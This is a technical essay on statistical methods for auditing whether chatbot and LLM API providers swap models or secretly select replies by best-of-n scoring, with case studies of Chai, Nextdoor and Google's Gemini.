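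To find border inputs, the auditor sends random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. On most of the services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, later collects three new answers to each, and checks whether the answer frequencies have changed.

The method is cheap because APIs charge by the token, and both the prompt and the reply are very short. At the average price of the services monitored, hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year. In laboratory tests on nine open models, the method detected changes about as well as a version of the character test that cost 30 times as much. It could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

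Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. There was no announcement explaining most of the other changes.

Selection of whole replies could change how often each first word appears, depending on how the operator handles short requests. Suppose the operator switches from single draws to best-of-4 selection and scores the one-word candidates directly. If a prompt originally had two equally likely first words, the one with the higher score would rise from 50% to 15/16, or 94%, even if the scores were very close, because only their order matters. An auditor who knows that the original split was even would need about 15 replies to that prompt to detect the change with the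 usual 1% false positive rate and 90% power.

The published threshold would probably miss best-of-four selection, because the field study counted only changes above 0.5. With three new answers per prompt, the average difference in frequency would rise from about 0.25 to 0.44. The effect would be smaller if the operator generated all four candidates together, because the same rounding errors might then produce the same word each time. If the operator instead scored full replies and then shortened the winner, the frequency of the first word would change only to the extent that the word predicts the full reply's score.

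This method also can't detect selection that was already running when monitoring began. Comparing the service with another that runs the same model might reveal it, because border inputs should be much harder to find on the service that uses selection. At an exact tie, three single draws produce more than one answer 75% of the time, but three best-of-4 replies do so only 18% of the time. No one has tried this comparison, and differences in hardware could have a similar effect.

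Results at temperature 0 may also be weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many services behave differently at exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it, for unclear reasons. An operator could have special code for that setting, and might well switch selection off there because the candidates would be nearly identical.

### Fingerprints from obscure facts

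The audit in *KBF* identifies a model by its answers to factual questions. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and none answers very obscure questions consistently. The audit therefore uses questions between these extremes, to which one model keeps giving the same answer while others give different ones. For example, GPT-5.4 gives the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C. The answer needn't be correct, as long as the model repeats it.

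The auditor asks the reference service for such facts and keeps only those whose answers stay the same when the wording or the temperature changes. The coin test described at the start then checks whether the suspect service's answers differ from the reference answers more often than the reference service's own repeated answers do. In controlled trials, this method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model.

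*KBF* also compared methods under six configurations, most of which added a role such as customer support, a different temperature or retrieved documents. The character test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials, while the knowledge test raised no false alarms.

The knowledge test flagged 7 of 28 live endpoints on six platforms that resell access to other companies' models. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the decision threshold, with 8.2% and 9.0% of answers differing from the reference, compared with 4.3% when the reference service was tested against itself. The clearest case was an endpoint advertised as Claude Opus 4.6, where 47.9% of answers differed.

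Best-of-n selection could not plausibly explain that last result. If single draws differ on 4.3% of answers, best-of-4 selection could raise the share to at most 16%, and only if the unusual answer always scored highest. Reaching 47.9% would take at least 15 candidates per reply.

A knowledge fingerprint would hardly detect best-of-n selection. The auditor keeps only questions that get the same answer every time, so the candidates rarely differ on anything the test measures. The main audit also runs at temperature 0, where candidates barely differ at all.

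This makes the fingerprint useful as a control. An auditor could run it alongside a rank test that uses a reward model. If the service passes the fingerprint test but fails the rank test, a completely different model is unlikely to be the cause, and the auditor can concentrate on selection, hidden prompts, temperature and further training. If it fails both, the service probably runs another model, and the rank test result is weak evidence of selection.

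### Operators who treat auditors differently

All these tests rely on auditors getting the same service as everyone else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* shows how easily an operator who recognises test queries can defeat audits that use well-known benchmark questions or ask the model to name itself. Best-of-n selection is particularly easy to hide this way, because switching it off for a suspected test query also saves the operator computing power.

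An operator that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them with single draws and use best-of-n selection for other users. No statistical test can detect this if the auditor sees only the replies to those queries, because they really are single draws. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) likewise argues that a platform that knows a fairness audit's queries and what the auditor measures can give answers that pass, whatever it does for other users.

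Auditors can make their prompts harder for an operator to recognize. The rank test by Zhu and colleagues takes its prompts from real conversations and sends each one only once, while the character test repeats every prompt several times. *KBF* lets auditors generate new questions for each audit. But Zhu and colleagues did not evaluate the rank test against an operator who knows exactly how it works.

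Another approach assumes that the operator will recognise some of the queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values with the Cauchy combination test, which gives great weight to the smallest ones. If 19 prompts have a p-value of 0.5 and one has a p-value of 0.001, the combined p-value with equal weights is about 0.02, so one unrecognised prompt can be enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. But testing each prompt separately requires sending it repeatedly, which is itself a sign of an audit.

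Replies that ordinary users have already received would be better evidence. If users donated conversations, an auditor could send the same prompts to the chatbot and compare the scores of the two sets of replies. If users get best-of-4 replies and the auditor gets single draws, the auditor's own replies can serve as the reference. With the real score, about 35 pairs would be enough, as in the earlier test with one reference reply per prompt. The main difficulties are that chatbots personalise their replies and that people may donate their most unusual conversations.

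Secure hardware could help if operators cooperate. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that using one reduced total output by less than 3% in a test with 64 simultaneous requests. The proof would have to cover the whole path to the user, because an operator could otherwise run an approved single-draw program four times and forward the best result.

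### Closed chatbots without a reference model

An auditor can't download the weights of a closed chatbot such as ChatGPT to build a reference model. The auditor can use the company's API instead, which often offers a model with the same name, but the API's replies can differ from the chatbot's for many reasons and aren't guaranteed to be single draws.

A chatbot can behave very differently in its chat window than through the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems on nine benchmarks and found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat window than through the API. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap on one test of common sense was 19 points. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o directed users to help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. GPT-5 showed smaller differences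 and behaved better through the API.

*Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, found that the largest and most consistent gaps between the live service and the reference model were in readability, formatting and engagement behaviour. One would expect these gaps if the chatbot selected replies by an engagement score, but also if it had a hidden prompt written for a consumer product. The hidden prompt is the simpler explanation because chatbots commonly have one.

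Comparing a provider's chat service with its API doesn't show why their outputs differ. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared product recommendations from the ChatGPT and Gemini chat windows with those from their APIs. Gemini's API cited 661 different websites, compared with 376 in its chat window. According to the paper, such gaps don't measure the effect of the access method itself, because the model configuration and other parts under the provider's control also differ.

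*Challenges of Auditing* argues that regulators should require developers of consumer health chatbots to give researchers an API that reproduces what consumers get. To audit selection, researchers would also need that API to include the single-draw switch described earlier.

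## Chatbots whose operators say they select replies

A few operators have said that they select replies. They have little to gain from inventing this, so their statements are good evidence that people outside research labs have received selected replies. The statements also give auditors a service where a working test should detect selection, which live audits have so far lacked. But most of the statements are more than a year old, and operators change their systems often.

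### Chai

The most detailed account comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine and colleagues describe the system as it was in early 2023. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels. For each turn, it generated several candidate replies, and a much smaller reward model, usually based on GPT-2, selected the one to show.

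Chai didn't pay people to rate replies. It took its labels from what users did next. One label recorded whether the user kept talking, for instance by sending at least two more messages. Another recorded whether the user pressed the retry button, which asks for a different reply. The company ran live experiments in which some users got selected replies and others got single draws, and the choice of label made a large difference:

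| What the score predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention here is the share of new users still active 30 days after their first conversation, and the changes are relative to the group without a reward model. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 percentage points. The score that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least, so an auditor who guesses that Chai selects for engagement still has to guess which kind of engagement it selects for.

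The default was four candidates. Going from four to eight lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and going from four to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. The paper gives the second figure's margin of error as "X", evidently an unfilled placeholder. The figure is still plausible, because two doublings produced almost exactly twice the gain of one. An undated Chai Research blog post likewise reports that performance rose linearly with the logarithm of n. This is close to what theory predicts, since the best of 4, 8 and 16 draws from a normal distribution are on average 1.03, 1.42 and 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so each doubling adds a similar amount.

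According to the same post, Chai couldn't test 32 candidates because the delay was too long. The app was serving over 70 million replies a day at the time, so even four candidates per reply would have meant generating about 280 million candidates a day.

### Does Chai still do it?

A timeline on Chai Research's website dates best-of-4 selection to March 2023 and best-of-8 to December 2023. In September 2024 the company began serving a reward model with 13 billion parameters to all users, which suggests that selection was still running then. The timeline continues to December 2025 but gives no later value of n.

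William Beauchamp, the founder and chief executive, gave a higher number in an interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. He said that Chai never generates just one completion, and that "we want to generate 16 completions" and pick the best. His simple example of a score was a model that predicts whether the user will respond. The transcript is undated, but it mentions the stir over DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3 model, which suggests late January 2025. Chai Research's *Applied Research* page lists a talk dated January 28, 2025, which may be this interview. The page also lists rejection sampling, Chai's usual term for best-of-n selection, among the techniques the company works on.

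There is little evidence for the period after that. The headlines on Chai Research's *AI Post Training* page are about reinforcement learning on a much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and don't mention how the app chooses replies. Training on user signals could have replaced selection, since it gets some of the same benefit while generating only one reply. But according to the timeline, an earlier round of preference training, in March 2024, "stacked well" with the existing reward model, so the company had a reason to keep both. Selection probably continued into 2025. It is not publicly known whether Chai still used it in late 2026, or with what n.

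This makes Chai a known positive for 2023 and 2024, but only a likely one today. If a test found no selection in the current app, the test might be too weak to detect it, or Chai might have stopped selecting replies.

### Timing and streaming

Many chatbots stream their replies, showing each word as the model writes it. An operator who scores complete replies can't do this, because the model has to finish all the candidates first. Beauchamp gives this as the reason Chai has never streamed. He says that with streaming, a reply can take ten seconds to finish because the user is already reading, but without it Chai has to finish in about four, which rules out some larger models.

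Slower replies also reduce engagement. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations got 3.0% shorter, and with a two-second delay they got 6.1% shorter. At that rate, the 6.9% gain from doubling the candidates would offset the loss from about 2.3 extra seconds of delay. The team kept n at 4 in later experiments as a compromise between quality, computing cost and delay.

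Genuine streaming is fairly strong evidence against selection among complete replies, though not against selection before each paragraph. An interface can also display a finished reply gradually, which an auditor can check for by requesting replies of very different lengths. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, a 20-token reply takes 0.4 seconds and a 400-token reply takes 8 seconds. The first word should arrive about equally fast in both cases with genuine streaming, but several seconds later for the long reply if the operator selects among complete replies.

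A late first word is much weaker evidence, because a moderation filter that checks the complete reply before releasing it causes the same pattern. Hidden reasoning also delays the first word, although that delay should depend more on the question's difficulty than on the answer's length.

Timing might still help to distinguish a filter from selection. The auditor could send one prompt many times and compare each reply's delay with its length. With a single draw and a filter, longer replies take longer, so delay and length should correlate strongly. With best-of-4 selection, the delay depends on the longest of the four candidates, which is often not the one the user sees. If lengths follow a bell curve and the score does not depend on length, the covariance between one candidate's length and the longest length is a quarter of the variance of a single length. The standard deviation of the longest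 length is 0.70 times that of a single length, so the correlation is 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. At n = 16 it is about 0.12.

If ordinary network noise lowers the single-draw correlation to 0.9, about 14 timed replies are enough to distinguish it from 0.36 at a 1% false positive rate and 90% power. This is only a calculation, and several things could invalidate it. Hidden reasoning of varying length or a busy server would also weaken the correlation. A score that favours long replies would strengthen it, because the longest candidate would then often be selected. Chat messages can also be so short that their lengths hardly affect the delay. Timing is therefore only a reason to investigate a service further.

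### A design for auditing Chai

Chai is unusually convenient to audit because the company has published much of the information an auditor needs. The audit design below uses calculated query counts, and nobody appears to have carried it out.

The reference model would come from the weights that Chai has released. For the score, the auditor could use one of Chai's own reward models. A third party adapted one of these to make *reward-model*, according to that model's card. The Chai model's file name includes "170000000", which matches the 170 million rows of user signals in Chai's blog post. The original would be a better choice than the adaptation, because the adaptation's card has almost no information about its training data.

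Chai's users can create their own characters, so an auditor can write the character description instead of guessing it, though the company may add its own instructions. The app's retry button gives more replies to the same prompt, but an auditor should use it sparingly because Chai treats a retry as a sign of a bad reply and might handle the next reply differently.

The auditor could then run the earlier test with one reference reply per prompt, which takes about 31 prompts at n = 4. At n = 16 the served reply should win 94% of the comparisons, so about 11 prompts are enough, or 14 by the exact count.

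The main complication is that Chai mixes several models. In the system described in *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), one of three models was picked with equal probability on every turn, and it wrote a reply based partly on the other models' earlier replies. The three were Pygmalion 6B, Vicuna 13B and a 6-billion-parameter model of Chai's own. Each already used best-of-n selection with a reward model, so the system first picked a model at random and then selected among that model's candidates. In a 30-day test on the app, the mixture kept users more engaged than OpenAI's far larger GPT-3.5.

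An auditor can copy the mixture by also picking a model at random for each reference reply. The test is then fair but noisier, because a selected reply from the weakest model may score lower than a single draw from the strongest. Suppose the three models' average scores are one standard deviation apart, as measured on one model's replies to one prompt. The served reply's win rate at n = 4 then falls from 80% to about 73%. The next table shows how this changes the number of prompts needed, with one reference reply per prompt.

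| Reference and score | Prompts at n = 4 | Prompts at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, real score | 31 | 11 |
| Three mixed models, real score | 59 | 20 |
| One model, substitute score with a correlation of 0.3 | 420 | 143 |
| Three mixed models, substitute score with a correlation of 0.3 | 730 | 250 |

All of these are feasible. Getting the mixture's proportions wrong is a more serious problem. If the auditor assumes equal shares but the app sends 60% of turns to the highest-scoring model and 20% to each of the others, the average score will be 0.4 standard deviations higher than the auditor expects, even without selection. With about 135 prompts, the auditor would usually mistake this difference for selection, even with a perfectly known reference distribution. Uneven shares are quite likely, because Latent Space reports that Beauchamp describes Chai's routing as a recommender system,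 which would tend to favour models that users like.

The auditor can avoid this error by comparing served replies only with single draws from the highest-scoring model. No mixture of single draws, however uneven, should win more than half of these comparisons, provided that this model's scores are higher across the whole range and the auditor hasn't missed a better model. In the same example, best-of-16 selection still wins 70% of the time, so about 75 prompts would be enough to detect it. Best-of-4 selection wins only about 51%, too close to half for any practical audit to detect. The auditor can therefore rule out uneven mixing as an explanation if Chai draws 16 candidates, but probably not if it draws four.

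All this describes the app as it was in 2023. By the company's timeline, Chai was running ten models with 24 billion parameters in its production mixture by October 2024, and it added two with 235 billion in December 2025. It had also repeatedly trained its models on user preferences. Replies from today's app would score higher than replies from the old published models on almost any engagement measure, whether or not the app selects replies. An audit today would need Chai to provide its current models or a setting that turns selection off.

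The app's safety measures have changed too. Chai AI (2026) announced on July 12 that the app was going through Apple's App Store review and that the company had introduced "an entirely new AI governance system". If that system blocks some replies and has the model generate replacements, it also selects replies, by a safety score. An auditor who compared replies from before and after July could easily mistake its effect for that of the engagement score.

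The published parts are probably most useful for building a replica. Researchers could run the three models with Chai's reward model, switch between single draws, best-of-4 and best-of-16, and check whether the tests detect the differences predicted in the table. This would be the validation experiment described earlier, with a realistic score instead of an invented one.

Irvine and colleagues also released the user conversations used to train their reward model, about 50 million partial dialogues that each end in a chatbot reply. These could supply realistic prompts. Some of the replies may predate the reward model. If so, they are single draws that real users received, and a test should not flag them. Researchers would first have to confirm the dates with Chai.

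### Nextdoor's email subject lines

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, used predicted clicks to select subject lines for emails about new posts, rather than chatbot replies. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a reward model trained on clicks from earlier experiments chose between the first few words of the post and a line written by ChatGPT. Compared with always using the post's opening words, this raised sessions by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%.

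The reward model was essential to the gain. When Nextdoor used ChatGPT's lines without it, clicks didn't improve noticeably, and in one example the ChatGPT line got only 56% as many as the post's own words. ("Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" lost to "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get".)

Nextdoor (2024) described the technique to its business customers in plain words and called it "best-of-n sampling". In a follow-up paper, *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024), the reward model again chooses from a pool of rule-based and generated lines. The two candidates in the deployed system don't come from the same reference model, so the formula for the winner's rank doesn't strictly apply.

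Email subject lines are easier to audit than a chatbot's replies in one respect, because anyone who receives the email can compare the subject line with the post and see whether it was rewritten. If urgent health alerts keep their original words while other posts get a rewritten line, some process is choosing between the two. But a fixed rule, such as "never rewrite an alert", could produce the same pattern without a reward model.

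Collecting an email from more recipients wouldn't help an auditor much, because Nextdoor stores the winning subject line for each post and reuses it. A post goes to about 600 people on average, but 600 copies of its email would count as a single observation. The auditor would need many different posts, and would also have to allow for experiments in which some users get another system's subject lines.

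### Google's drafts and parallel reasoning

Google has described best-of-n selection in its general-purpose chatbot, Gemini. According to *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated on July 25, 2024, the app drafts several versions of a response, runs a safety check on each, ranks the remaining versions by quality, and presents the highest-scoring version or versions. The overview does not give the number of drafts or the method of measuring quality. It is good evidence about the app in mid-2024, but several generations of Gemini have followed, so it is weak evidence about the app in late 2026.

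According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps* help page, users can also open other drafts of the latest response for some prompts. Where this feature is available, an auditor can test for selection without a reference model. If the app displays the best of three drafts first, an auditor who has the score used to choose it should find that the first draft always scores highest. Without selection, the first draft would score highest a third of the time, and would do so five times in a row in only 0.4% of audits. With a substitute score that has a correlation of 0.3 with the real one, the auditor would need about 130 prompts.

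This test could separate selection from training, which can't be done from replies alone, because the auditor sees the rejected drafts as well as the chosen one. A model trained to imitate selection would write better drafts, but the first would be no better than the rest. The test assumes that Google generates all the drafts in the same way. If it generated the alternatives later, or at a higher temperature to make them more varied, the first draft might score higher even without selection.

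Google has more recently described a different technique. *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* presents Deep Think, a mode for difficult problems that generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering. Google says the Gemini 3 version, released to subscribers in December 2025, explores several hypotheses at the same time. Neither description mentions a separate model that scores finished replies.

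If Deep Think combines two ideas into one answer, that answer need not be among the original candidates. An auditor then can't rely on the rule that best-of-n selection makes a reply at most n times as likely, or on the formula for ranks. The auditor also can't assume that turning on Deep Think changes only n, since Google trained the model to make use of the longer reasoning.

Deep Think also shows that a long wait reveals little about selection. 9to5Google (2025) reported that its answers usually take a few minutes. InfoQ (2025) judged the August version unsuitable for interactive uses such as chat because it needs so much time to reason. Users choose to turn on the mode and expect to wait, whereas Chai users have no setting that controls how many candidates the app discards.

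An expert's guess about another company's system is not a disclosure. In his interview, Beauchamp said that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models work by searching over many possible paths. The interviewer replied that OpenAI had never said so, and Beauchamp agreed that it was only implied.

### Correct answers and user reactions

A system that draws several answers to a math problem and keeps the right one is using best-of-n selection, just as Chai did. But the two affect users very differently, and an audit for one can easily miss the other.

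*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that when a problem has a checkable answer, developers can use a simple rule that gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. No such rule exists for a request such as "explain opportunity cost", so developers need a reward model to score subjective qualities.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of math problem 60% of the time. With four candidates and a perfect checker, the service fails only when all four are wrong, so its success rate rises to 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. An auditor with the right reference model would need about 13 such problems to notice. If someone tells the same service about a bad day at work, the checker can't rank the four candidates, so the reply is effectively a single draw. Selecting by a score that predicts user reactions would strongly affect the conversation about work but perhaps have no effect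 on the math problems.

An auditor worried about flattery or dependence should use personal, open-ended prompts and a score that predicts users' reactions. Unexpectedly good performance on mathematics is not evidence that a service selects for engagement.

Some scores combine user satisfaction with answer quality. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on how real users respond to a chatbot's answer in their next message. Under its labelling instructions, the top grade is reserved for explicit satisfaction and the next for enthusiastic follow-ups. If the user's attitude is unclear, the labeller may look at the answer, raising the grade if it is correct and helpful and lowering it if it is misleading or unsafe. If a chatbot selected replies with such a score, an audit might detect the selection within a few hundred queries. Measuring how much of the effect came from pleasing the user would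 require a second comparison, between replies of equal accuracy.
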